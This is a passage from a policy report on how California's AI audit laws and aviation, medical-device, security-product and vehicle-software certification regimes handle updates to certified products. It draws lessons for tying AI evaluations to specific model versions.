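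Under SB 813, designation as an independent verification organization (IVO) applies to the auditor and is not tied to any model version. Each year the IVO reports on its methods, governance, funding and application details, but SB 813 does not require it to report whether the models it assessed have changed. SB 813 also does not require developers to hire an IVO, and it states that it is not a state endorsement of any AI system or model.

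An earlier version of the bill would have gone much further. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it would have let private organisations certify AI models and applications and withdraw certification from those that fell short. In a lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, a court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care if the model was certified at the time of the injury. Courts would probably have had to decide whether a certificate covered an updated model. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a standard identified by the agency is relevant to such a case but does not decide it. A court may therefore still need to determine which version the auditor examined, but the statute gives no rule for doing so.

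From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the definition as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law on an AI system or model. A test of whether a model can carry out a cyber-attack would not count unless it was part of such an audit.

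To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, a description of its services, its operating procedure, any accreditations it holds and a list of the laws under which it audits. It must assign people with the necessary skills to each audit, but the law does not require the agency to test those skills before registration. The agency must publish a prominent notice that registration is not an endorsement. A registration number is therefore weaker evidence of competence than an IVO designation or a laboratory accreditation, both of which involve assessing the applicant.

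Registered auditors must give the company they audit a signed and dated report with the audit's scope, results and limitations, including gaps in the evidence or access. They must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. The law does not expressly require the report to identify a model version, and it sets no expiry date or trigger for a new audit. Such rules could still come from regulations, which the agency may adopt, or from widely recognised industry standards, which auditors must follow where suitable ones exist.

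Kalkar and colleagues propose the kind of rule that both statutes lack. Under it, every IVO finding would apply only to a specified version, with its components and uses, and the evaluator would review the finding when the developer deploys an updated model. They also recommend designating IVOs for defined categories of work, much like accreditation scopes, so that an organisation designated to evaluate AI tutors would not automatically qualify to assess cyber capabilities.

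SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards audit requirements. Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November 2026 whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) want outsiders to check developers' safety claims. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argues that specialist organisations working to government standards could keep technical facts separate from political decisions. In Fathom's proposal, the government licenses IVOs, and developers volunteer for certification in return for partial protection from lawsuits. Competition between IVOs is meant to improve the science of measuring safety, and an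 IVO that fails to uphold the standards can lose its licence.

The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, objects that developers would choose and pay their auditors, and would prefer those that did the minimum quickly and cheaply. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages of loans, and took their business elsewhere if an agency refused the top rating. The agencies were government-certified, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were too small to threaten them. Scholl adds that some AI customers might not demand strict audits either, because others would bear some of the harm from an accident.

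Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one, but Scholl argues that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve IVOs under Fathom's proposal.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and that a separately governed administrator select and pay the evaluators. The fund would also give grants for new testing methods, so innovation would not depend on competing for developers' business. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists also favours pooled payment, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. It is a good way to address shopping for auditors, though it would need legislation and a fund administrator that the industry could not control.

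California's laws deal with only part of the problem. The criteria in SB 813 allow IVOs to accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, but not payment that depends on the results. AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own work and from negotiating for a job with the company during an audit. It also bars them from assigning anyone who held a relevant position there in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead. Neither law prevents a developer from hiring a more accommodating auditor the next year. But the enacted laws do not offer the protection from lawsuits that Fathom proposed, so a developer gains less from a lenient audit than it would under the scheme Scholl criticises.

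Scholl's case rests on an analogy, and there is no record yet of competing IVOs to test it against. But there are already signs of similar pressure. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want developers to let them back in. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter urging companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest, and to give several groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff. Giving several groups access would help even if the same party still pays, because an evaluator is less likely to omit a serious problem if a competitor may report it.

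Making audits compulsory would not necessarily make them thorough. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. But Bauer-Kahan argues that strong legal requirements can prevent tests that are only for show. Who is right probably depends on how precisely the law describes the audit. A rule that required an annual audit without naming the versions to examine would be easy to satisfy by auditing an old model.

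A developer also saves time and money if its auditor agrees that an update is too small to need new tests, and an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to agree. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the common fund set aside money for retesting and release it when documented risks or evidence justify new tests. Neither the companies that pay into the fund nor the original evaluator could veto them.

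## How aircraft certificates handle design changes

California's laws leave open how far an audit of one model version applies to the next. Aviation authorities have detailed rules on this question for aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the first Boeing 737 in December 1967. In October 2026 it approved the 737 MAX 10, which can carry nearly twice as many passengers, by amending the original 737's certificate. The rules let a manufacturer reuse evidence from earlier versions only if it justifies doing so.

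### What a type certificate contains

A type certificate is an aviation authority's approval of a design for an aircraft, engine or propeller. The American rules are in Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* (2026). Under Part 21, a certificate includes the type design, the operating limitations, a data sheet and the regulations with which the FAA has recorded compliance. The type design consists of the drawings, specifications, materials and manufacturing processes that define the product. It must also contain any other data needed to judge, by comparison, the airworthiness of "later products of the same type". AI evaluation reports rarely include similar data for judging later versions of a model.

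A certificate's data sheet names the approved models and their limits. The FAA's *Type Certificate Data Sheet A16WE* (2005), for the 737, has a separate entry for each model. The 737-100 entry gives the model's approval date and lists six versions of one Pratt and Whitney engine, so it does not cover a 737-100 with any other engine. A draft of the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* lists 17 models under this data sheet, from the 737-100 to the 737-10.

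The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues its own certificate for the 737. Its 118-page data sheet (EASA, 2025) sets limits in similar detail. For example, a 737-400 with one arrangement of exits may carry up to 188 passengers, and the airline needs a fourth cabin crew member when it carries more than 150. For the oldest models, EASA mostly refers to the FAA's requirements and adds a few of its own, such as conditions for lithium batteries. The certificate can also cover operational data, including crew information and the list of equipment that may be out of order when an aircraft departs. In December 2025 the EASA sheet listed three MAX models, the 737-8, 737-9 and 737-8200. The FAA later approved two more, but this did not add them to the European list.

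An FAA type certificate normally has no expiry date and remains in force until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends, revokes or ends it. This is reasonable for a design that stays fixed unless someone follows a procedure to change it. An open-ended approval would be much less reasonable for a model name, because the developer can point the name to a different model, as happened to "larch" in September in the first section's invented example.

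### Approving the design and approving each aircraft

A type certificate approves a design, and each aircraft built to that design also needs an airworthiness certificate confirming that it conforms to the design and is safe to operate. The maker flight-tests each aircraft and generally needs a production certificate to build the design in series. The production certificate requires a quality system that the FAA can inspect, and it includes a production limitation record listing the models the maker may build.

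KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) describes the same division for the MAX 10. The FAA had found that the design met safety standards, but Boeing still had to show that it could build the aircraft consistently. Approving a design does not ensure that the factory assembles each aircraft correctly. In 2024 a panel came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in mid-air, which renewed scrutiny of Boeing's manufacturing.

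Part 21 also requires the applicant to show, before an official test, that the aircraft conforms to the type design, and to give the FAA a statement saying so. The applicant may not then change the aircraft before presenting it for the test unless the FAA agrees. The March checkpoint of Larch would have failed the conformity requirement, since the developer intended to train the model for three more weeks before selling it.

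### Minor change, major change or new certificate

After the FAA approves a design, how it treats a proposed change depends on the change's likely effect and on who proposes it. eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* (2026) sets out the first test, and the wider Part 21 rules set out the others.

| Decision | Test | What the applicant does |
|---|---|---|
| Minor change | It has "no appreciable effect on the weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics" or anything else affecting airworthiness | Uses an approval method acceptable to the FAA, before submitting data |
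| Major change by the certificate holder | Any change that is not minor | Applies for an amended or a supplemental type certificate |
| Major change by another company | The same | Applies for a supplemental type certificate |
| New type certificate | The change is "so extensive that a substantially complete investigation of compliance" is necessary | Applies as if for a new product |

A major change needs supporting data, and the applicant must show that both the change and the "areas affected by the change" comply. For example, if an airline wanted a much heavier galley at the back of the cabin, engineers would have to examine the galley, the floor beneath it and the aircraft's balance, but they would not normally have to retest the engines.

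A change is major by default, so a maker needs a reason to call it minor. A mistaken classification can still be hard to catch, because the maker can approve a minor change before sending the FAA any data about it. The engineer who replaced Larch's safety filter in June had similar freedom, but had no procedure that a regulator had accepted beforehand.

Supplemental certificates let companies modify aircraft that they did not design. A company that converted Boeing passenger aircraft into freighters would apply for one, whereas Boeing, as the certificate holder, could use either a supplemental certificate or an amendment to its original certificate. Legally, a supplemental certificate consists of the original type certificate and the FAA's approval of the change. The applicant must show that the altered product meets the requirements, not just that its own addition works. A business that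 fine-tunes another company's AI model would find a similar test demanding, because the training could alter behaviour that the business did not mean to change.

The rule for engines is even stricter about configurations. It limits approval of a major change to the specific configuration the applicant changed, unless the applicant names other configurations and shows that the change is compatible with them. By the same reasoning, approval of a new safety filter based on a test with one AI model would not extend to the developer's other models.

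### Whether old or current requirements apply

A maker who changes an old design also needs to know which edition of the safety requirements to meet. Under what engineers call the changed product rule, the starting point is the requirements in force when the maker applies for the change. The maker may use earlier ones in three situations:

- The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
- The FAA finds that the change does not affect the area in question.
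- The change affects the area, but the FAA finds that meeting the current requirement would be impractical or "would not contribute materially to the level of safety".

Even then, the maker generally cannot use requirements older than those in the existing certificate. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the "assumptions used for certification" are no longer valid. If a change introduces something so unusual that the current rules do not adequately cover it, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

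There are good reasons to allow older requirements. If every improvement made the whole aircraft subject to the latest rules, makers might leave out useful improvements to avoid the expense. An unchanged part may also have decades of service, which can be better evidence than a new test. The risk is that a family of aircraft grows through small steps without ever getting a full review. The 737-400 was 27% longer than the original 737, with a 17% higher maximum take-off weight, and two more generations followed. To limit this risk, the FAA has to consider each change together with all previous relevant changes.

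Part 21 applies a similar idea to monitoring. Twin-engine airliners need special approval, known as ETOPS, to fly routes far from an airport. Under one method, the maker must track and resolve specified problems across the world fleet while the aircraft builds up service experience. For a derivative of an approved combination of airframe and engine, the FAA can let the maker track problems only in the changed systems. If the derivative has a new type of engine, the maker must also track all problems with the engine's installation.

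### Changing and reusing certified software

Airborne software rarely wears out or breaks as a physical part does, and a small edit can affect distant functions, so developers need another way to work out what a change affects. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes traceability as the central requirement of the main standard, DO-178C, which replaced a 1992 edition in 2011. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, developers must be able to trace each system requirement through the software requirements to the source code and tests. They must also be able to trace each piece of code back to a requirement, and code without one counts as a fault even if it works.

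Suppose a developer changes how a cockpit display rounds fuel quantity. Traceability links connect the edited code to the display's requirements and tests, and also to the low-fuel warning if it uses the same rounded figure. The developer can record all this in a change impact analysis, a documented account of what a change affects and which earlier evidence still holds. Engineers then repeat the affected tests and run regression tests, earlier tests repeated to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Configuration records tie each result to the exact versions of the requirements, code and test procedure, so that a reviewer does not apply an old result to new code.

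A companion standard, DO-330, sets clear rules for reusing the software tools that developers rely on in certification work. As Zietsman describes the rules, a developer can reuse a tool without requalifying it if its version, requirements, operating environment, qualification level and records are all unchanged. If only the environment changes, the developer must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, an impact analysis determines which parts of the qualification the developer must renew. The developer can't judge this by the size of the edit, because even a one-line change may alter the output that the certification depends on.

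Aviation approvals can restrict evidence to a narrow use, as a record for the 737's flight-control system shows. The FAA's *737NG/737MAX Enhanced Digital Flight Control System Certification Summary* (2022) identifies revision G of a Boeing document, dated March 18, 2019, and two aircraft models, the 737-8 and 737-9. The approval supports one numbered project and is "not valid for any other purpose or application". An AI evaluator could easily include an equivalent sentence in a report. However, the approval came from a unit within Boeing that acts on the FAA's behalf, so the reviewer was not independent, despite the precise paperwork.

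### The 737 MAX and the growth of MCAS

The FAA approved the 737 MAX 8 as a derivative of earlier 737s. Boeing (2017) announced the amended type certificate on March 9, 2017, after a test programme that began just over a year earlier with four aircraft. Two MAX 8s crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that can push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS responds to the angle of attack, the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, and in both accidents it acted on false readings. During development, Boeing had given MCAS more power to move the nose. Not every safety assessment accounted for this change, and not every reviewer knew about it, so some of the evidence behind the approval described a weaker version of MCAS than the one on the aircraft.

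The change happened during the assessment, before the approval, so it resembles the gap between Larch's March checkpoint and its April release more than the later change of filter. Rules on reporting updates after certification would not have helped. Under the changed product rule, a change is significant if it invalidates earlier assumptions, but the FAA can apply that test only if its reviewers know which assumptions have changed.

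The use of an amended certificate does not explain the accidents on its own. Under Part 21, an applicant for an amendment must show that every affected area complies, and an applicant for a new certificate could also fail to tell reviewers about a late change. But approval as a derivative may have made the problem more likely by directing attention to a limited list of differences. All 17 models in the FAA's draft report share one pilot qualification, which saves airlines money on training. A manufacturer that wants to keep that advantage has a commercial reason to describe a new function as a small difference. AI developers have a comparable reason to call an update minor if a major update would require new tests.

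The MAX also shows that some reviewers are hard to classify as inside or outside the company. The FAA allows authorised organisations to carry out certification work on its behalf, so it does not have to employ specialists for every task. It describes Boeing's unit as an independent group within the company that represents the FAA. Boeing therefore pays some of the people who check its work. Similarly, NVIDIA owns the laboratory that inspects systems built with its products.

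### What Congress and the FAA changed

In 2019 the FAA stopped allowing Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX. The FAA could then check each new aircraft directly, but these checks could not correct a mistake in the approved design. To address such mistakes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026), the law added requirements for documenting safety assessments and for evaluating human factors, meaning how pilots respond to the aircraft and its warnings. Better documentation is relevant to the MCAS failure because some assessments had not kept up with changes to the design.

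The FAA's approval of the 737 MAX 7 on August 3, 2026 shows the first effects on new models. The FAA (2026) stated that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. Before approval, it required changes to the flight-control software, the alerting system and the engine anti-ice system. Boeing (2026) says testing began in 2018, so this amendment took about eight years from first tests to approval.

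The MAX 10 followed on October 20. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that it was the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law, after nearly 1,000 test flights. It has an improved angle-of-attack system meant to address concerns from the two accidents.

The MAX 10's approval also triggered deadlines for older aircraft. From October 2027, a 737 MAX will need the improved angle-of-attack system, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, before it can get a new airworthiness certificate. Aircraft already in service have until October 2029. By then, the individual aircraft as well as the type design must include the improvements or equivalents (Federal Register, 2025). Boeing had delivered more than 2,300 MAX aircraft by the end of June 2026. No comparable mechanism in AI evaluation obliges a developer to correct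 earlier models when a successor is approved.

It is too early to know how well the reforms work, since Boeing does not expect to deliver the first MAX 10 until 2027, according to KJZZ. The FAA has already raised the limit on Boeing's production and, in July 2026, allowed the company to resume issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and the 787. Both decisions may reflect improvement at Boeing, but the second also returns some responsibility for checking finished aircraft to the manufacturer.

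### Machine-learned components

A component that has learned its behaviour from data does not fit DO-178C well. Engineers can trace conventional code line by line to the requirements it implements, but they can't do this for the weights of a neural network. Zietsman quotes a finding from an EASA report on neural networks that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". He adds that a language model may give different answers to identical inputs, which makes tests harder to repeat. Not every network has this second problem. For example, one that identifies a runway in a camera image can give the same output for the same image every time, even though its weights can't be traced to requirements.

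The existing certificate rules fit a model frozen before approval much better than one that keeps learning in service. A frozen model's weights could form part of the type design, and a mechanic could use a hash to confirm that an aircraft carried the approved file. If the model kept learning on board, its weights would soon differ from the approved ones, and two aircraft of the same type would gradually diverge in behavior. Under Part 21 as written, each round of learning would look like a change in type design that someone had to classify as minor or major. Regulators could in principle approve limits within which a model may learn, but they would need evidence that it stayed safe everywhere within those limits.

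The rest of a system's configuration can change even when the model's weights are frozen. For systems that look up documents, Zietsman suggests stating which changes trigger a new review, such as an update to the document collection beyond a set size.

European bodies are working on rules for machine-learned components. EASA has proposed guidance on trustworthy AI in aviation, and the standards body EUROCAE has been drafting a standard called ED-324, with a target date of December 2026. According to Zietsman, the draft replaces the trail from requirements to code with a record of the data and training that produced the model, and it replaces predictable outputs with statistical limits on performance. It also defines the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. In the Larch case, a training record would have shown a reviewer what training took place in the three weeks between March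 and April, but the reviewer would still have needed tests to find out what that training did.

Zietsman wants to apply the older discipline to the documents that govern an AI system, such as its system prompt. Each document would state how to check its requirements and when its authority ends. A document is easier to control than a set of weights, and stating an end date takes little effort. But a developer who followed the proposal still wouldn't know how a model will respond to a revised document. Anthropic misjudged this when it instructed Claude Code to write less. Zietsman's paper also promotes his own framework for writing such documents, so he has an interest in finding current ones inadequate.

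### How far the comparison with AI holds

The aviation rules depend on engineers being able to tell which areas a change affects. They usually can, because aircraft have stable parts whose loads, heat and airflow follow known physics. For changes to an AI model's weights, this often fails, as it did in the experiments with narrow fine-tuning and quantization. A developer could seldom justify claiming that further training had left a particular behaviour unaffected, so most retraining would probably count as a major change under the FAA's test.

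Changes outside the weights, such as Larch's new safety filter, are closer to the aviation case. The developer would still need to check whether the changed part is connected to other parts of the system, for example whether the new filter also rewrites users' requests before they reach the model.

Aircraft makers test every aircraft because two built to the same drawings can differ. AI developers have an advantage here because they can use a hash to confirm that two copies of a model's weights are identical. This advantage does not extend to the rest of the configuration.

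Aviation's timescales are harder to apply to AI. An application to change an airliner's type certificate stays open for five years, and Part 21 allows for extensions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and its successor a week apart. A review as long as the MAX 7's would outlast the commercial life of most AI models. To avoid delaying routine changes, aviation regulators let manufacturers approve minor ones through an accepted method. That requires telling minor changes from major ones in advance, which OpenAI failed to do with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

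AI evaluators can often make up for weaker traceability by repeating more of their tests. Flying another 2,000 hours after each small edit to an aircraft's software would be impractical, but an evaluator with a suitable automated test could repeat all 400 attempts on every new version of Larch. This works less well for tests that need human experts.

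## How certificates for medical devices, security products and vehicle software handle updates

Medical devices, security products and cars receive software updates far more often than an airliner receives an amended type certificate. Regulators have found different ways to avoid a full review of each update. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a set of changes to a medical device before the maker carries them out. Security certificates name a particular version, and a certification body reviews the maker's later changes. Vehicle authorities approve a carmaker's process for issuing updates and link the approved functions to a software identifier.

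### When a software change needs a new FDA review

Most AI-enabled medical devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 FDA authorisations of such devices between 1995 and June 2026, of which 1,553 were 510(k) clearances. After clearance, the maker must submit a new 510(k) for a major change in the device's intended use, or for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device".

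FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) turns this rule into a series of questions for the maker:

| Question about the change | Usual result if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does it only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? | No new submission |
| Does it only return the device to the specification that FDA last cleared? | No new submission |
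| Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control? | New submission |
| Does it require a new or altered safeguard to prevent serious harm? | New submission |
| Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance tied to the intended use? | New submission |

The maker answers these questions itself. If it concludes that no submission is needed, it records its reasons and keeps them in case FDA inspectors ask to see them. The regulation is binding, but the guidance that interprets it is not.

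A change that improves a device can require a new submission, just as one that makes it worse can. A company that retrains its software to find many more tumours would probably need one, because it intends to change the device's effectiveness significantly. If the maker's risk assessment shows that a change could have a significant effect, the maker must submit even if all its routine tests succeed. A maker that has decided not to submit must reconsider if a test gives an unexpected result.

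FDA also tries to stop a device from changing substantially through a series of small updates. The maker has to compare each new version with the last one FDA cleared, rather than the version it replaces. Ten updates that are each too small to require a submission could therefore require one together. The FAA likewise has to consider an aircraft change together with earlier ones, but for medical devices the maker assesses the combined changes.

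### Approving changes in advance

These rules are awkward for machine learning, because retraining usually aims to change performance. In 2019, FDA proposed a solution called a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the device. Once the plan is approved, the device maker can make the changes specified in it without a new submission. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022.

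The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the modifications, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains how these parts fit together:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make, and the characteristics and performance the changed device should have.
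- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. It includes acceptance criteria that the maker chooses before it sees the results.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests in the protocol keep those risks under control.

If a plan doesn't describe a change, the maker goes back to the ordinary questions about whether the change is significant. If the plan permits that kind of change but the change fails the protocol, for example by missing an acceptance criterion, the maker will probably need a new submission, because a plan contains only changes that would generally have needed one anyway. A maker that releases a significant change in either case risks seizure of the product or a court injunction.

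The 2024 edition covers models that update automatically as well as models that engineers retrain by hand. A device that keeps learning in service could therefore in principle have an approved plan, although such a system fits aviation's rules badly. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the current edition also covers labelling and includes a flowchart for deciding how to handle a modification.

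### Fibresolve: one update inside its plan

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses lung CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease that is hard to tell from about 200 others. It reports either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". Specialists use the result with other evidence before deciding whether to do invasive tests such as a biopsy.

The first version used only the CT scan. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, Imvaria tested it on the records of 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. Fibresolve flagged 41% of the patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and did not flag 87% of the others (its specificity). FDA disagreed with the study's definition of success, which it thought favoured the device, and found only "a small probable benefit". It authorised Fibresolve but required a further study after launch, partly because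 the scans dated from 2005 to 2018 and might not represent modern equipment.

In November 2025 FDA cleared a version of Imvaria's Fibresolve with a change control plan. The plan permits three modifications: a new model architecture, new training data, and additional inputs alongside the CT scan (FDA, 2025). For each, Imvaria must compare the new version with the previous one, using the statistical standards from the original authorisation. The brief public summary of the impact assessment gives nearly the same benefits, risks and precautions for all three, so a reader can't tell whether Imvaria would test a new architecture any differently from a new input.

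*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that Imvaria developed under this framework. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also takes as inputs the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air a person can breathe out. It combines this network's assessment with the original model's. If any of the three values is missing, the original model is used alone. The update therefore changes the architecture and adds inputs, two of the three kinds of change the plan permits, but the training patients came from the same group as before.

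The protocol required evidence that neither sensitivity nor specificity had fallen by more than ten percentage points. The researchers ran both versions on the original 300 patients:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed because both intervals lie well above −10. It found three more cases of IPF and raised three fewer false alarms. The two versions disagreed on about ten patients, and version 2 was right about roughly eight of them, which could be due to chance. These results are good evidence that the update did not make Fibresolve much worse for patients like these, but only weak evidence that it made Fibresolve better. The paper calls the gains modest and not statistically significant.

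Using the same patients twice makes the comparison precise, because a difference in the results cannot come from a difference in the patients. But it also keeps the original study's weaknesses. The scans are still from 2005 to 2018, so the comparison does not address FDA's concern about modern equipment. The plan also keeps standards from a study whose design FDA had criticised. Several of the paper's authors work for Imvaria, and the paper acknowledges that its study is not a new, independent validation.

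A ten-point margin could also let performance decline gradually if Imvaria compared each new version only with the previous one. Two updates could each lose eight points and still pass, given enough patients to measure the loss precisely. The protocol limits this by also requiring each update to meet the original device's criteria for sensitivity and specificity. For changes made without a plan, FDA's comparison with the last cleared device protects against gradual decline more directly.

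### Fibresolve: changes outside its plan

Fibresolve's instructions do not allow doctors to use it to rule out IPF. Selling it for that purpose, or to diagnose a different lung disease, would change its intended use. The plan does not cover such a change, so Imvaria would need a new submission even if the model stayed the same. The plan also does not cover replacing the CT scan with an ordinary chest X-ray, because it requires Imvaria to keep the original inputs.

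The plan permits a new architecture, but if version 2's sensitivity had dropped too far, Imvaria could not have released it under the plan.

The plan was itself a change that FDA reviewed. The 2025 clearance describes it as an update to the original device. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues date the plan to the first authorisation, but FDA's clearance is better evidence of what the agency reviewed and when.

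An outsider can confirm that the plan exists, because a field in FDA's public database shows whether the agency authorised one. The field doesn't show whether a hospital is running version 1 or version 2, so the hospital depends on Imvaria's labelling for that. FDA recommends that makers update their labelling with a description of each change and the device's current performance.

Such plans were still unusual in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI devices it counted for that year, including 15 in radiology. The more recent total of 1,614 authorisations by June 2026 does not show how many devices had plans. It does imply an average of about 279 authorisations a year since the start of 2023, so the 168 may not include every AI device from 2024. The share with a plan has probably changed since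 FDA issued its final guidance in December 2024.

### Common Criteria: a certificate for one version

The FDA can exempt a security patch from review because the agency's main concern is whether the device still works safely. Patches are harder to handle under a security certificate because they change what the evaluator examined.

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. The maker first writes a security target, a document that states the product's version and its claimed security functions. It also describes the evaluated configuration, which may require the customer to switch off certain features or use particular hardware. A licensed laboratory tests the product against these claims, and a national certification body issues the certificate. A customer who installs the right version but turns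 on an excluded feature is using a configuration that the laboratory did not evaluate.

Microsoft's certificate for Windows 2000, issued in October 2002, covered only the operating system with Service Pack 3 and one specified hotfix. In July 2003 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw, and in August the Blaster worm began infecting unpatched computers through it. Customers who kept exactly to the certified version would have been exposed to the worm, but installing the patch meant running software that the certificate did not name.

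Countries that recognise each other's certificates for security products handle updates through a procedure called assurance continuity. The maker sends the certification body an impact analysis report, which lists every change since certification and explains how each affects the earlier evidence. The body then decides whether the update is a minor or major change. For a minor change, it adds the new version to the public record without asking the laboratory to repeat its work. For a major change, such as a new security function that the maker wants the certificate to cover, the laboratory evaluates the product again and reuses whatever earlier results still hold. Aviation also distinguishes minor from major changes, but an aircraft maker can often approve its own minor ones.

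This kind of maintenance shows only that the changes did not undermine the original evidence. It doesn't include a new search for weaknesses, so a product whose certificate was maintained last month may never have been tested against attack methods discovered since the first evaluation. For this reason, a certification body can also order a reassessment, in which the laboratory tests an unchanged product against current attacks.

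Certificates also expire. Under the international arrangement they are normally valid for five years, and the American scheme normally lists a product for only two years unless the maker has its certificate maintained. An expiry date is crude because it doesn't depend on how much the product or its attackers have changed, but it works even if the maker never reports anything.

### FIPS 140-3: what a maker can claim on an untested system

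FIPS 140-3 is the American government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software components that encrypt data and manage keys. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the validation programme with Canada's cyber security agency. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and the certificate lists the module's version and the operating environments in which the laboratory tested it, such as a particular operating system on a particular processor.

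Customers often need to run the module in an environment where it wasn't tested. If the code needs no changes, the maker can declare that the module also works there, which the programme calls vendor affirmation. The module keeps its validated status, but NIST makes no statement about whether it operates correctly in that environment or how strong the keys it generates there will be. A careful customer can therefore tell whether an environment was tested, vouched for only by the maker, or neither.

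AI evaluation has no equivalent of the middle category, though one would often be useful. When a cloud company hosts a model that an evaluator tested on the developer's own service, the developer could state publicly that it expects the model to behave the same way there and that no outsider has checked. Customers would then know they were relying on the developer's word.

Validation can lag far behind development, as it did for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Its developers released version 3.1.2 in August 2023 and obtained FIPS 140-3 validation for that version's cryptographic module in March 2025, the same month that regular support for the 3.1 series ended. OpenSSL separates the module from the rest of the library, so a customer can keep the validated 3.1.2 module and install a newer release of everything around it. Most security fixes therefore don't change the validated module.

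A flaw inside the module is harder to deal with because even if the maker fixes it quickly, the fixed module is a new version that the certificate does not name. NIST offers a shorter review for fixes to publicly known vulnerabilities, but until that review is finished, customers must choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a fixed one that has not been validated. A government agency allowed to use only validated modules may have to leave the flaw in place to comply.

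Regulators have begun to make allowances for patches. FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for American federal agencies, published a policy in 2025 that gives providers room to use patched versions of validated modules. The EU's cybersecurity certification scheme, which builds on Common Criteria, lets a certification body assess a maker's patching process as part of the product's certification. The maker can then release certain urgent fixes before the body reviews them. This resembles the FDA's change control plan, except that the maker commits in advance to a way of handling flaws it does not yet know about.

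### UN Regulation No. 156: approving the update process

Updates sent over the internet can alter a car's steering, braking and driver assistance after an authority has approved the car. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, sets rules for these updates in the EU, Japan and other countries that apply it. The United States does not apply the regulation, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles.

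A carmaker first has to show an approval authority that it has a sound software update management system, which is an organised process for assessing, testing, recording and delivering updates. The resulting certificate lasts up to three years. On its own, the certificate would have the same weakness as the management-system certificates for AI companies, so the regulation adds requirements for each type of vehicle. The vehicle's other approvals, such as those for brakes or steering, also remain in force.

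Before each software update, the carmaker must assess whether the update affects any system that an authority has approved, and whether it adds or enables functions that the vehicle did not have at approval. If the update would change the approved characteristics, the carmaker has to ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. Otherwise, the carmaker records its assessment and sends out the update.

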